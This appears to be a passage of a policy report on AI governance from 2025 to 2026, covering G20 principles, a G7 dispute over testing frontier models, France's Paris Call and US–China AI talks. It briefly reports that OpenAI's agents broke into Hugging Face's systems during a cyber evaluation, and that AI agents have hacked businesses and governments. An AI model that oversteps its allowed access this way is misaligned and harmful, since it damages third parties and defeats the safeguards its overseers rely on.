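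President Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The leaders who attended still adopted a declaration by consensus, according to PTI's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability key pillars of inclusive growth, says G20 Declaration*. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, complained afterwards that South Africa had routinely ignored American objections to consensus texts, Polity's *Poland to join US-hosted G20 summit as South Africa is shunned* (2025) reports. The G20's plans to share computing power more widely therefore lacked the support of the US government, whose country has most of the leading AI developers.

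### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The US Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted an Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Executives from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part. According to the US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026), the ministers reached consensus on a statement with six "pillars" and on a separate set of principles.

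The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) sets out 24 aims in three parts, covering a technology from early research to widespread use. It never mentions AI by name. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said the principles could apply to "any novel development and within any legal system", as quoted in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The most important aims for AI regulation are in the last part.

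| Subject | What the ministers aim to do | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Apply the rules of each sector to new technology "where appropriate" | When those rules are not appropriate |
| New rules | Focus them on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address | Who decides what is novel |
| New regulators | Nothing | Whether to create one |
| Delay | Consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" | How much weight to give it |
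| Standards | Promote standards based on performance and outcomes | Which outcomes, and how to measure them |

Under the first aim, a medical regulator would deal with AI in scanners and a financial regulator with AI in lending. These regulators know their sectors and can already punish companies that break the rules. But if one general-purpose model can help with a loan application, a diagnosis and a cyberattack, each regulator may see only part of the problem. A government could reasonably call this a novel consideration and write a new law for it without contradicting the principles.

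News reports made the text sound stricter than it is. Eastland's Bloomberg article, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, says the document calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Neither the principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a clause. TechRepublic also wrote that the principles favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave governments that advice at the meeting, but the ministers did not adopt it in either text.

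The aim on delay is reasonable in itself. Suppose an AI tool would prevent 200 hospital deaths a year, and a proper test would take six months. Waiting for the test would lead to about 100 deaths that the tool could have prevented. If there is a one in ten chance that the tool has a hidden flaw that would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed, releasing it untested would kill 200 people on average, so the test is worthwhile if it would find the flaw. If the chance is one in a hundred, the average falls to 20 deaths and the delay does more harm. For a frontier model, nobody has reliable figures for either side of this calculation. A minister who wants to avoid a rule can estimate the lost sales fairly easily, but the harm the rule would prevent is much harder to estimate.

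The ministers also agreed on nine "AI Prosperity Objectives" for training workers and students (G20, 2026). One would give students access to powerful computers through internships, fellowships and doctorates paid for by industry, which continues South Africa's interest in computing power on a smaller scale. Companies and universities can support the objectives through a voluntary "AI Prosperity Compact". The White House announced no funding or deadlines for either, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

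### What the texts contain on testing and risk

The Carolina Principles mention testing often, mostly as a way to get products to market. Governments aim to support regulatory sandboxes and other real-world tests of whether a technology is feasible and how well it performs, and to use the results when they write or revise regulations. This is firmer than the G20's position in 2019, when members only took note of the OECD's recommendation on controlled environments for testing AI.

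The ministers want faster approval for pilot projects because "supervised environments carry lower risk". This is usually true of a delivery drone flying over an empty field, but less certain for a capable AI agent. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Such tests need strong safeguards themselves.

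The second pillar of the ministerial statement (G20, 2026), on public services, covers another kind of evaluation. Governments aim to develop metrics for individual uses of AI and to track whether pilots deliver benefits. For example, a tax office could measure whether a chatbot shortens waiting times and how often it answers incorrectly. This would help the office decide whether to buy the chatbot, but would not show whether the underlying model can help someone attack the office's computers.

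The fifth pillar is called "AI for Standards and Standards for AI". The first half refers to using AI to compare different countries' technical standards. The ministers think this could reduce "duplicative testing" and help officials compare safety and performance data. Suppose a company makes electric heaters for two countries that each require their own safety tests. An AI system could read both standards, find the tests that measure the same thing under the same conditions, and list the remaining tests that the company still has to do separately. Officials in both countries would have to check the list and agree to accept each other's results.

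This is the closest the G20 comes to governments relying on one another's tests, but the ministers had trade in goods and other products in mind. The method needs detailed written standards in which AI can find matching procedures, and governments have few such standards for dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

On standards for AI itself, the ministers wrote that competition "alongside standards" can help companies develop secure and trustworthy models, and that consumers will determine which models best meet their needs. Consumer choice may work for speed, price or accuracy, which customers can judge for themselves, but it works badly for misuse, because the victims of a cyberattack are usually not customers of the model the attacker used. A customer might even prefer a model with fewer safeguards.

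The ministers ended the pillar by encouraging members to "advance measurement science for AI". The national AI institutes do this work, so a government could cite the phrase to justify giving its institute more money. But the ministers did not mention the institutes or the International Network, or commit to any joint work.

The word "risk", including in phrases such as "risk-based", appears four times in the ministerial statement, twice about supply chains and once in a general aim to protect people from risks. "Safety" appears only in the passage on comparing data between trading partners. The ministers did not mention frontier models, tests before release, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control in either text. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the US government was running voluntary tests of powerful models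 before release at the time. Washington evidently did not need the G20 to endorse such tests, so their omission does not show that it thought they were useless.

### Whether every member agreed

According to IANS, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, and other reports repeated this. The number is misleading because only 19 of the G20's 21 members are countries.

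The attendance list in *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* names 17 member countries, the EU and the African Union. With the United States as host, that makes 20 of the 21 members, all but South Africa. The list also includes Poland, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury had described as a guest at the finance ministers' meeting that ended the day before.

South Africa's government confirmed its exclusion from the American meetings three weeks later, when its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said in New York that he was disappointed that other members had not spoken out against it, according to SABC News' *Lamola criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings* (2026).

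The ministers accurately call themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". Every member that took part agreed, but the country that had held the presidency the year before was not invited. The British government's page for the statement has a similar phrase.

South Africa's absence probably made no difference to the text, since the principles demand so little that it might well have accepted them. Its absence matters more as a precedent, because a future host could also leave out a government that it expects to object and still claim consensus. An opinion piece in Semafor's *South Africa, the G20 and the new US presidency* had urged the other members to boycott meetings if South Africa was excluded. Instead, all of them sent representatives to the first meetings of the US presidency in December 2025, according to the attendance list in The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent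 as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*.

### Why the EU, China and Russia could accept it

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, supported the aim of more innovation but warned about attacks by "rogue" AI models. She told Eastland after the meeting that agreement was difficult among so many countries, and that governments should also prepare for such risks together. Her objection was therefore mainly that the ministers had left this out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also raised the need for international standards and oversight at the meeting, according to InfoCom.

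The EU could still join the consensus because the text does not require it to change any law. Phrases such as "consistent with applicable legal frameworks" protect the AI Act, and the EU can argue that the act covers risks that older laws did not. American officials can cite the same principles when they press the EU to loosen its rules. Both sides can use the text because the ministers did not settle whether frontier models need special regulation.

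China and Russia had good reasons to accept it too. In both texts, the ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while "allowing for" international discussions, whereas the leaders had promised in New Delhi to promote such discussions. A government that does not want foreigners to examine its AI companies would be more comfortable with the newer wording.

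The 2026 language on political values is also milder. The 2019 principles refer to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The ministers acknowledged those principles in 2026, but they themselves wrote only of "fundamental freedoms".

China had another reason to like a text without safety limits. Eastland reports that, days before the agreement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using such limits to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China access to the company's most powerful models. TechRepublic interprets China's agreement as tactical, and argues that both superpowers benefit when outsiders put few limits on their AI industries. This is plausible, but it is one journalist's view and is not based on any statement from Beijing. The timing may also have helped, because Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump a few weeks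 later for talks that would include AI.

At the finance meeting that same week, China rejected four paragraphs of the statement, while the other members present accepted all of it. According to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026), China objected to text on trade imbalances and debt, but not to the paragraphs on AI. This makes its acceptance of the Carolina Principles a little more meaningful, since it was evidently not agreeing to everything to please its hosts.

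### The Miami summit and the value of a broad text

The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, Trump's golf resort near Miami, where the United States will present the principles for formal adoption. On 30 October, the US invitation list still left out South Africa, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026), although the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had asked Washington to include it.

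The foreign ministers' failure to agree on a joint text in Atlanta on 31 October is a bad sign for the summit. Rubio explained that the warring parties were "around the table", according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The Carolina Principles have a better chance of winning the leaders' agreement than most subjects, because ministers have already agreed on them and they do not concern the wars. The leaders could adopt them separately even without a general declaration. If the principles appeared only in a chair's statement, the ministers' agreement would still stand, but the leaders would not have endorsed it.

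Supporters of the G20's broad membership can argue that no smaller group could have produced this agreement, and that AI talks that include China, the United States, India and the African Union are worthwhile even if the first results are modest. The G7 can write a more detailed code, but without China's participation.

Critics can reply that the G20 gets everyone to agree by removing whatever is in dispute, and the Carolina Principles largely support that criticism. The ministers wrote "where appropriate" so often that it is hard to think of an AI policy in any member country that clearly violates the text. Because the principles are compatible with both the EU's AI Act and the American preference for voluntary tests, they give developers little idea of what the EU or the United States will require next.

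People in many countries disagree about whether governments should begin with existing rules and consider the drawbacks of delay, and the ministers leaned towards the American answer. Critics therefore go slightly too far if they claim that only undisputed points survived. Politicians who oppose a new AI law at home can now quote the G20. The text may have more influence in such domestic debates than on relations between governments.

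The finance ministers' statement suggests a better use of the G20's broad membership. The ministers recognised that AI poses risks to the financial sector and welcomed forthcoming guidance from the Financial Stability Board on how financial firms can adopt AI responsibly. They also supported the Financial Action Task Force's work on criminals who use AI for fraud. Members as different as China and the United States work through these two bodies, but the G20 has no equivalent body for testing frontier models.

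A group this large would be a poor place to exchange secret results on biological weapons. Its members could more realistically agree to warn each other when an AI model attacks computer systems across borders, which would be a small step towards what Virkkunen wanted. The United Kingdom could propose such an agreement when it takes over the presidency for 2027. South Africa's ambassador in Washington said in Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) that South Africa is already talking to the British about the 2027 summit.

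## 2026: the G7 dispute over access to frontier models and a common testing group

In 2026, the G7 dealt with frontier models much more directly than the G20 did. France, which held the presidency, wanted the members to test the most capable models together and tell each other about incidents. But most developers of these models are American, and in June the US government ordered one of them to deny foreigners access. For the rest of the year, the members disagreed about who should have access to the models and who should test them.

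### What the ministers agreed in May

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May. In their joint declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not mention loss of control. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had come closer to addressing it, since it covers models that copy themselves or train other models.

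To improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", the ministers promised to start talks that would include the OECD and members of the International Network. This promise brought the institutes that run the tests into the G7's discussions. But comparing frameworks would not by itself make test results comparable, as was true of the crosswalk between the United States and Singapore.

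Even this took some negotiation. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said afterwards that she had wanted the members to recognise the need to discuss AI security. The United States did not accept this at first, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). The biggest disagreement with the United States was about AI's energy use.

The ministers also supported "AI openness", which includes open-source models that others can download and adapt. A government can test a downloaded model without asking the developer or the developer's government. Two weeks later, foreign users suddenly lost access to a model that they could reach only through the company that runs it.

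### The US order to Anthropic

On 12 June Anthropic took its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an order from the Trump administration. The order barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using them, according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that Anthropic shut down both models for all customers because, the company said, it would otherwise have had to verify every user's nationality.

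The US government cited national security but did not publicly specify the danger. Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could repair them, and one plausible danger was that an attacker could use the same ability against a bank. The Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the government's concern, a potential security issue, did not justify the order.

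Trump also called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). The post made it harder for other governments to tell whether he was reacting to a danger in the models or to a quarrel with the company.

Nationality is a crude basis for a security rule. The order treated a British bank that wanted to repair its software the same way as a foreign criminal who wanted to attack it. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, the order would also have let an American criminal keep using the models.

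Allied governments reacted mostly with concern about their dependence on American companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the G7 summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

### What the leaders asked their officials to do at Evian

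The leaders met in Evian, on Lake Geneva, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, writes that the G7 had held a formal session with company heads at only one earlier summit, at Deauville in 2011.

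Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Financial Express reports that he also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". His proposal would have helped countries without testing institutes. It would also have suited OpenAI, because a company that sells worldwide would rather pass one common test than a different one in each country.

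The leaders did not create a forum. Their joint text on AI is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is mostly about trade, energy and economic imbalances. It contains three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should coordinate with financial supervisors and with representatives of banks and technology companies.
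- The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together specialists from financial authorities, should "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of recent developments in frontier models.
- Cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions should talk more within the existing G7 groups. The leaders only "encourage" this.

In *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, published by The Straits Times, Reuters described the first task more strongly, as "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. An assessment would normally produce findings, but the leaders asked only for further discussion and set no date for a report.

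The request to the Cyber Expert Group mainly continued existing work. In October 2025, the group had encouraged governments to monitor AI developments and deal with the cybersecurity risks, according to HM Treasury (2025).

Starting with finance was sensible because banks in different countries depend on one another's systems, and financial supervisors can usually order a bank to fix a weakness. The British AI institute, by contrast, has no legal power over developers. But supervisors cannot prepare banks for a new model's abilities until somebody has measured those abilities. The leaders did not ask anyone to test models, and they gave the digital ministers no new task.

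### How "trusted partners" was meant to work

The order to Anthropic led the leaders to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreigners use advanced American models despite the restrictions. According to Reuters, the partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

A French bank that became a partner could have a model search its payment software for flaws and repair them before an attacker found them. If France itself were the partner, hospitals and power companies might also qualify, but someone would have to decide which French users to admit and what would happen if one of them leaked access. The leaders did not publish answers to these questions.

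This kind of access would not necessarily have helped anyone evaluate the models. A national AI institute needs an unreleased version with the safeguards off to evaluate a model, while a bank can do its repairs with the ordinary version and its safeguards.

Supporters of the scheme appealed to American interests. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that the American and European financial systems are connected, so a successful attack on a European bank could also hurt American ones.

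Macron's commercial argument is strong for models that companies use in everyday business. It is weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because a government that believes the model is dangerous may accept the lost sales. Von der Leyen's argument is stronger here because it gives Washington a security reason to share access.

Macron expected progress in the following weeks, while diplomats described the talks as "delicate and evolving". The leaders' joint statement did not mention trusted partners. The British AI institute would have been an obvious trusted partner, but in September the White House asked that new models be held back from it. This is strong evidence that no scheme was protecting allied testers by then. When the institute regained access in October, the British government did not credit a G7 arrangement.

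Macron said at Evian that France would spend more on its own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down.

### France's proposal and the chair's statement of 20 October

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made the subject more urgent. BetaKit notes that AI agents have also tried to hack other businesses and governments, sometimes successfully, and that political and industry leaders have become more worried about the risks.

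Le Hénanff met the other G7 ministers twice, in September and October. She asked them to commit to a high-level working group that would test the safety of the most advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. She described the attempt to the French Senate's economic affairs committee on 4 November. Politico Europe reported her remarks, and To Pontiki's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία* (2026) and UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relay them.

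France issued a chair's statement after the online meeting on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement's contents, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

France divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people, for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers' declaration in May also covered the misuse risks, but not loss of control. France could add loss of control more easily because a chair's statement does not need every member's approval.

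According to the statement, the ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, including before its release on the market. France did not list particular tests or propose requiring models to pass one. It wrote that the members' own approaches were converging. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had made a similar point in September at the G20 meeting that produced the Carolina Principles. She told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that Europe and the United States often end up addressing the same safety concerns. Even if they do, a binding European rule and a voluntary American test can leave developers with very different obligations.

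France wanted to build on existing work, with developers and independent experts taking part voluntarily. It named several bodies:

- the members' national institutions and the International Network, which have experience of running tests
- three standards organisations, or pairs of them: ISO-IEC, which works worldwide, and the European ETSI and CEN-CENELEC
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
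- the Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 already had four channels for discussing AI security. The last column of the table gives an example of what each could do if an AI agent broke into a bank in one member country through a flaw in widely used software.

| Channel | Who takes part, or where it belongs | What it could do after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | The digital ministers' track | Find out what the developer and the AI institutes know about the model |
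| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | Exchange technical details of the flaw |
| Cyber Expert Group | Specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Warn supervisors and banks elsewhere |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | The foreign ministers' track | Coordinate the diplomatic response if another state was behind the attack |

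All four could contribute, but each would have only part of the information. The cybersecurity agencies might know about the flaw but not the model, while the AI institutes might know that the same model had found similar flaws in a test. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) already aims to improve information sharing among its own members. In its statement, France suggests a dedicated high-level group as one way to improve coordination between the tracks, including during a serious, fast-moving incident.

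This is a different job from the one Le Hénanff described to the Senate. Coordinating ministries in an emergency requires senior officials who can be reached at night and can give instructions, while testing models requires technical staff, computing power and access to the models. France could have combined the two by letting senior officials set priorities and national institutes run the tests, but the proposal would then have needed rules on who chooses the models and who sees the results.

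According to the statement, the ministers were able to consider several possible measures, including the group. They did not decide to set it up. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* is more positive, reporting that the G7 "agreed to strengthen cooperation" and to consider common methods for assessing risk. The members may well have agreed on this in conversation, but they did not adopt a joint text.

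### The American objection and the French reply

Le Hénanff told the senators that her efforts had failed because the United States preferred its own approach. It was not ready to make a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She did not attribute the American refusal to disagreement about how serious the risks were.

An anonymous White House official told Politico that France had proposed a vague framework that could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which the official said brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

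The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since France's two descriptions of the group do not match. The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker. A fifth group would add meetings, but an official dealing with a cross-border attack would already have to contact all four existing channels. The US could have addressed both complaints by proposing a narrower task, such as a single contact point for incidents. The public accounts do not mention a counter-proposal.

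The request to wait is harder to judge because the accounts do not make clear what the Americans were assessing. If they were testing particular models, their results could give the other members a useful starting point. The US also has a good reason to go first, since its agencies have classified knowledge that some of the tests require. If the Americans were instead reviewing their policy on cooperation, the others might wait months and receive no test results. Le Hénanff did not say when the US would finish.

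In either case, test results are less useful to everyone if they arrive after a model's launch. But a hurried joint test could mislead the members. In the International Network's exercises, for example, faulty code lowered a model's score.

Commercial interests probably affected both governments. At the same Senate hearing, Le Hénanff argued against dependence on American and Chinese models and called for public purchasing to favour European suppliers, according to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026). American officials could reasonably suspect that French testing standards would also help French companies. France had similar grounds for suspicion, because CAISI, the US institute, has a mandate to secure American dominance in AI standards. A group in which both countries tested the same models would make it easier to notice if either side favoured its own companies.

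The US had not stopped signing joint G7 texts altogether. It joined the foreign ministers' declaration of 9 and 10 November, for example.

Le Hénanff regretted the refusal and said that France would continue the work with other Europeans. It would use the public research institute Inria and INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI. She also proposed resuming the G7 talks in December, which left France very little time before the American G7 presidency in 2027.

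### The Paris Call of 9 November

Five days after the Senate hearing, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video link. They included heads of state or government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK, as well as the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Some of them, along with companies and civil society groups, signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

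The signatories made three main commitments:

1. **A common framework for evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will establish shared methods for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control.
2. **Responsibility according to each actor's role.** Developers will publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
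3. **Warnings and information sharing.** The signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and will consider a dedicated international mechanism. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

These commitments cover most of what France wanted from the G7. Their language is also firmer than that of the 2023 code, under which developers only had to "work towards" sharing information about incidents. Companies signed the Paris Call themselves, whereas the G7 wrote the code and companies could choose whether to endorse it.

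The French presidency called the declaration the first to bring together AI companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which the signatories cite. The newer element is that companies and governments both signed the declaration but accepted different duties.

How much the second commitment requires depends on national policy. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Strict compliance would require a lot from a developer in a country with demanding standards, but could require very little where the authorities have not set any.

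Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée's communiqué on the Paris Call gives no timetable for carrying out the call's commitments and no penalties for breaking them.

### The shared collection of results

The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could contain red-teaming procedures, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. They also want the International Network to help make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

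This would go further than the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which developers describe how they test but rarely give figures. Kenya's government, for example, could look up a model on sale there and see what testers had found. Even an incomplete entry would be useful if it included the testers' basic settings.

The repository will be much less useful if each contributor decides alone what counts as sensitive. A company might publish a test its model passed and withhold one it failed. The signatories could reduce this problem by listing every evaluation they carry out, with its subject and date, even when they keep the score secret. In the passage on the repository, they do not say who will run or fund it. US and EU officials planned a similar public collection of metrics in 2022, but it is not known to have appeared.

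### One word that differs between the French and Canadian texts

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes areas of consensus from the meeting, including the urgent need for results in several fields. The Élysée's version lists these as "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The version on the Canadian prime minister's website leaves out verification.

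A company reports an incident by describing what happened, but somebody else has to examine the records to verify that description. If this is what the signatories meant by verification, they would need rules on access and confidentiality.

The missing word probably matters less than it seems, because it belongs to a description of the discussion and not to the commitments. The Canadian version also includes "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the second commitment, so Canada did not reject outside checks. The difference may come from a late edit made on only one of the two websites. A country that wants to hold the signatories to a promise of verification should rely on the passage about independent evaluation, which is harder to dispute.

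### Who signed and who stayed out

Six governments signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Canada and France are G7 countries. Four civil society and research organisations also signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The text is open to new signatories, but no later ones are known.

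Companies from all seven G7 countries signed, although five of the seven governments did not. The signatories included Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. These governments' absence therefore does not show that AI companies in their countries opposed the text. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did China.

The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting but did not sign. Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the British AI institute and said he would give AI a prominent place in the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, who had proposed Japan's eight AI principles to the G7 as communications minister in 2016, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment. But she stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, which may be why Japan did not sign a text that calls for a common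 framework.

The British government may have had its own reason. Its institute had only just regained access to the latest American models, and signing a French text that the United States had not joined might have put that access at risk. This is a guess, since Burnham is not reported to have given this reason.

The absence of the US and Britain matters because their institutes have the longest record of testing unreleased models. Of the six governments that signed, only Canada and France have their own institutes in the International Network. Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU. The signatories have secured promises from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have less experience than the US and British institutes in using the access those developers might give them.

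Foreign testers also cannot be sure of getting access. Although Anthropic has now promised to make independent evaluation easier, the US government could issue another order like the one in June and stop the company from admitting them. A company's signature is good evidence that it is willing to cooperate, but only the US government can promise not to block access.

France and Canada could start with models they can test without American permission. Mistral AI is French, Cohere is Canadian, and both have signed. If INESIA and the Canadian institute tested a model from each company and published the results in the same format, other governments could see how the common framework works before deciding whether to join.

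## 2024 to 2026: the United States and China discuss AI risks

In September 2026 the United States agreed to set up a warning channel with China, but later that autumn it turned down France's plan for G7 members to exchange information about AI incidents. The United States and China are rivals, but companies in both countries build frontier models and sell AI agents, so an accident in one could easily do damage in the other.

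### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement of 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and explained how their governments were dealing with AI risks. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they are not known to have held a second round while Biden was president.

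Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The United States, the UK and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

The pledge probably changed little for either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders did not define human control. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would arguably satisfy the wording, although the officer could hardly check the recommendation in that time. No talks on how to carry out the pledge are known to have followed. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

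### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials then added AI to their regular trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI.

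The leaders announced the channel and a regular dialogue at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ in small ways.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
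| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government evidently did not feel bound by this, since it used "AI" in its own text. The difference matters little unless US officials return to the older, narrower meaning of "super intelligence", which would leave the American text covering almost no incidents.

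Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders had different expectations of the talks. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry also wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a narrower agenda, suggesting that the two sides could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control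 and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from terrorists and other non-state actors.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

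The Shenzhen meeting is not known to have led to any exchange on testing. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for human control of AI, but does not mention military decisions (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

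As Bessent describes it, this agreement covers far more than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. But it is weaker evidence of a shared position, because the Chinese government did not confirm the military part. It is also unclear what either military would have to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. In an operation of 500 drone strikes, confirming every strike would require 500 human decisions instead of one.

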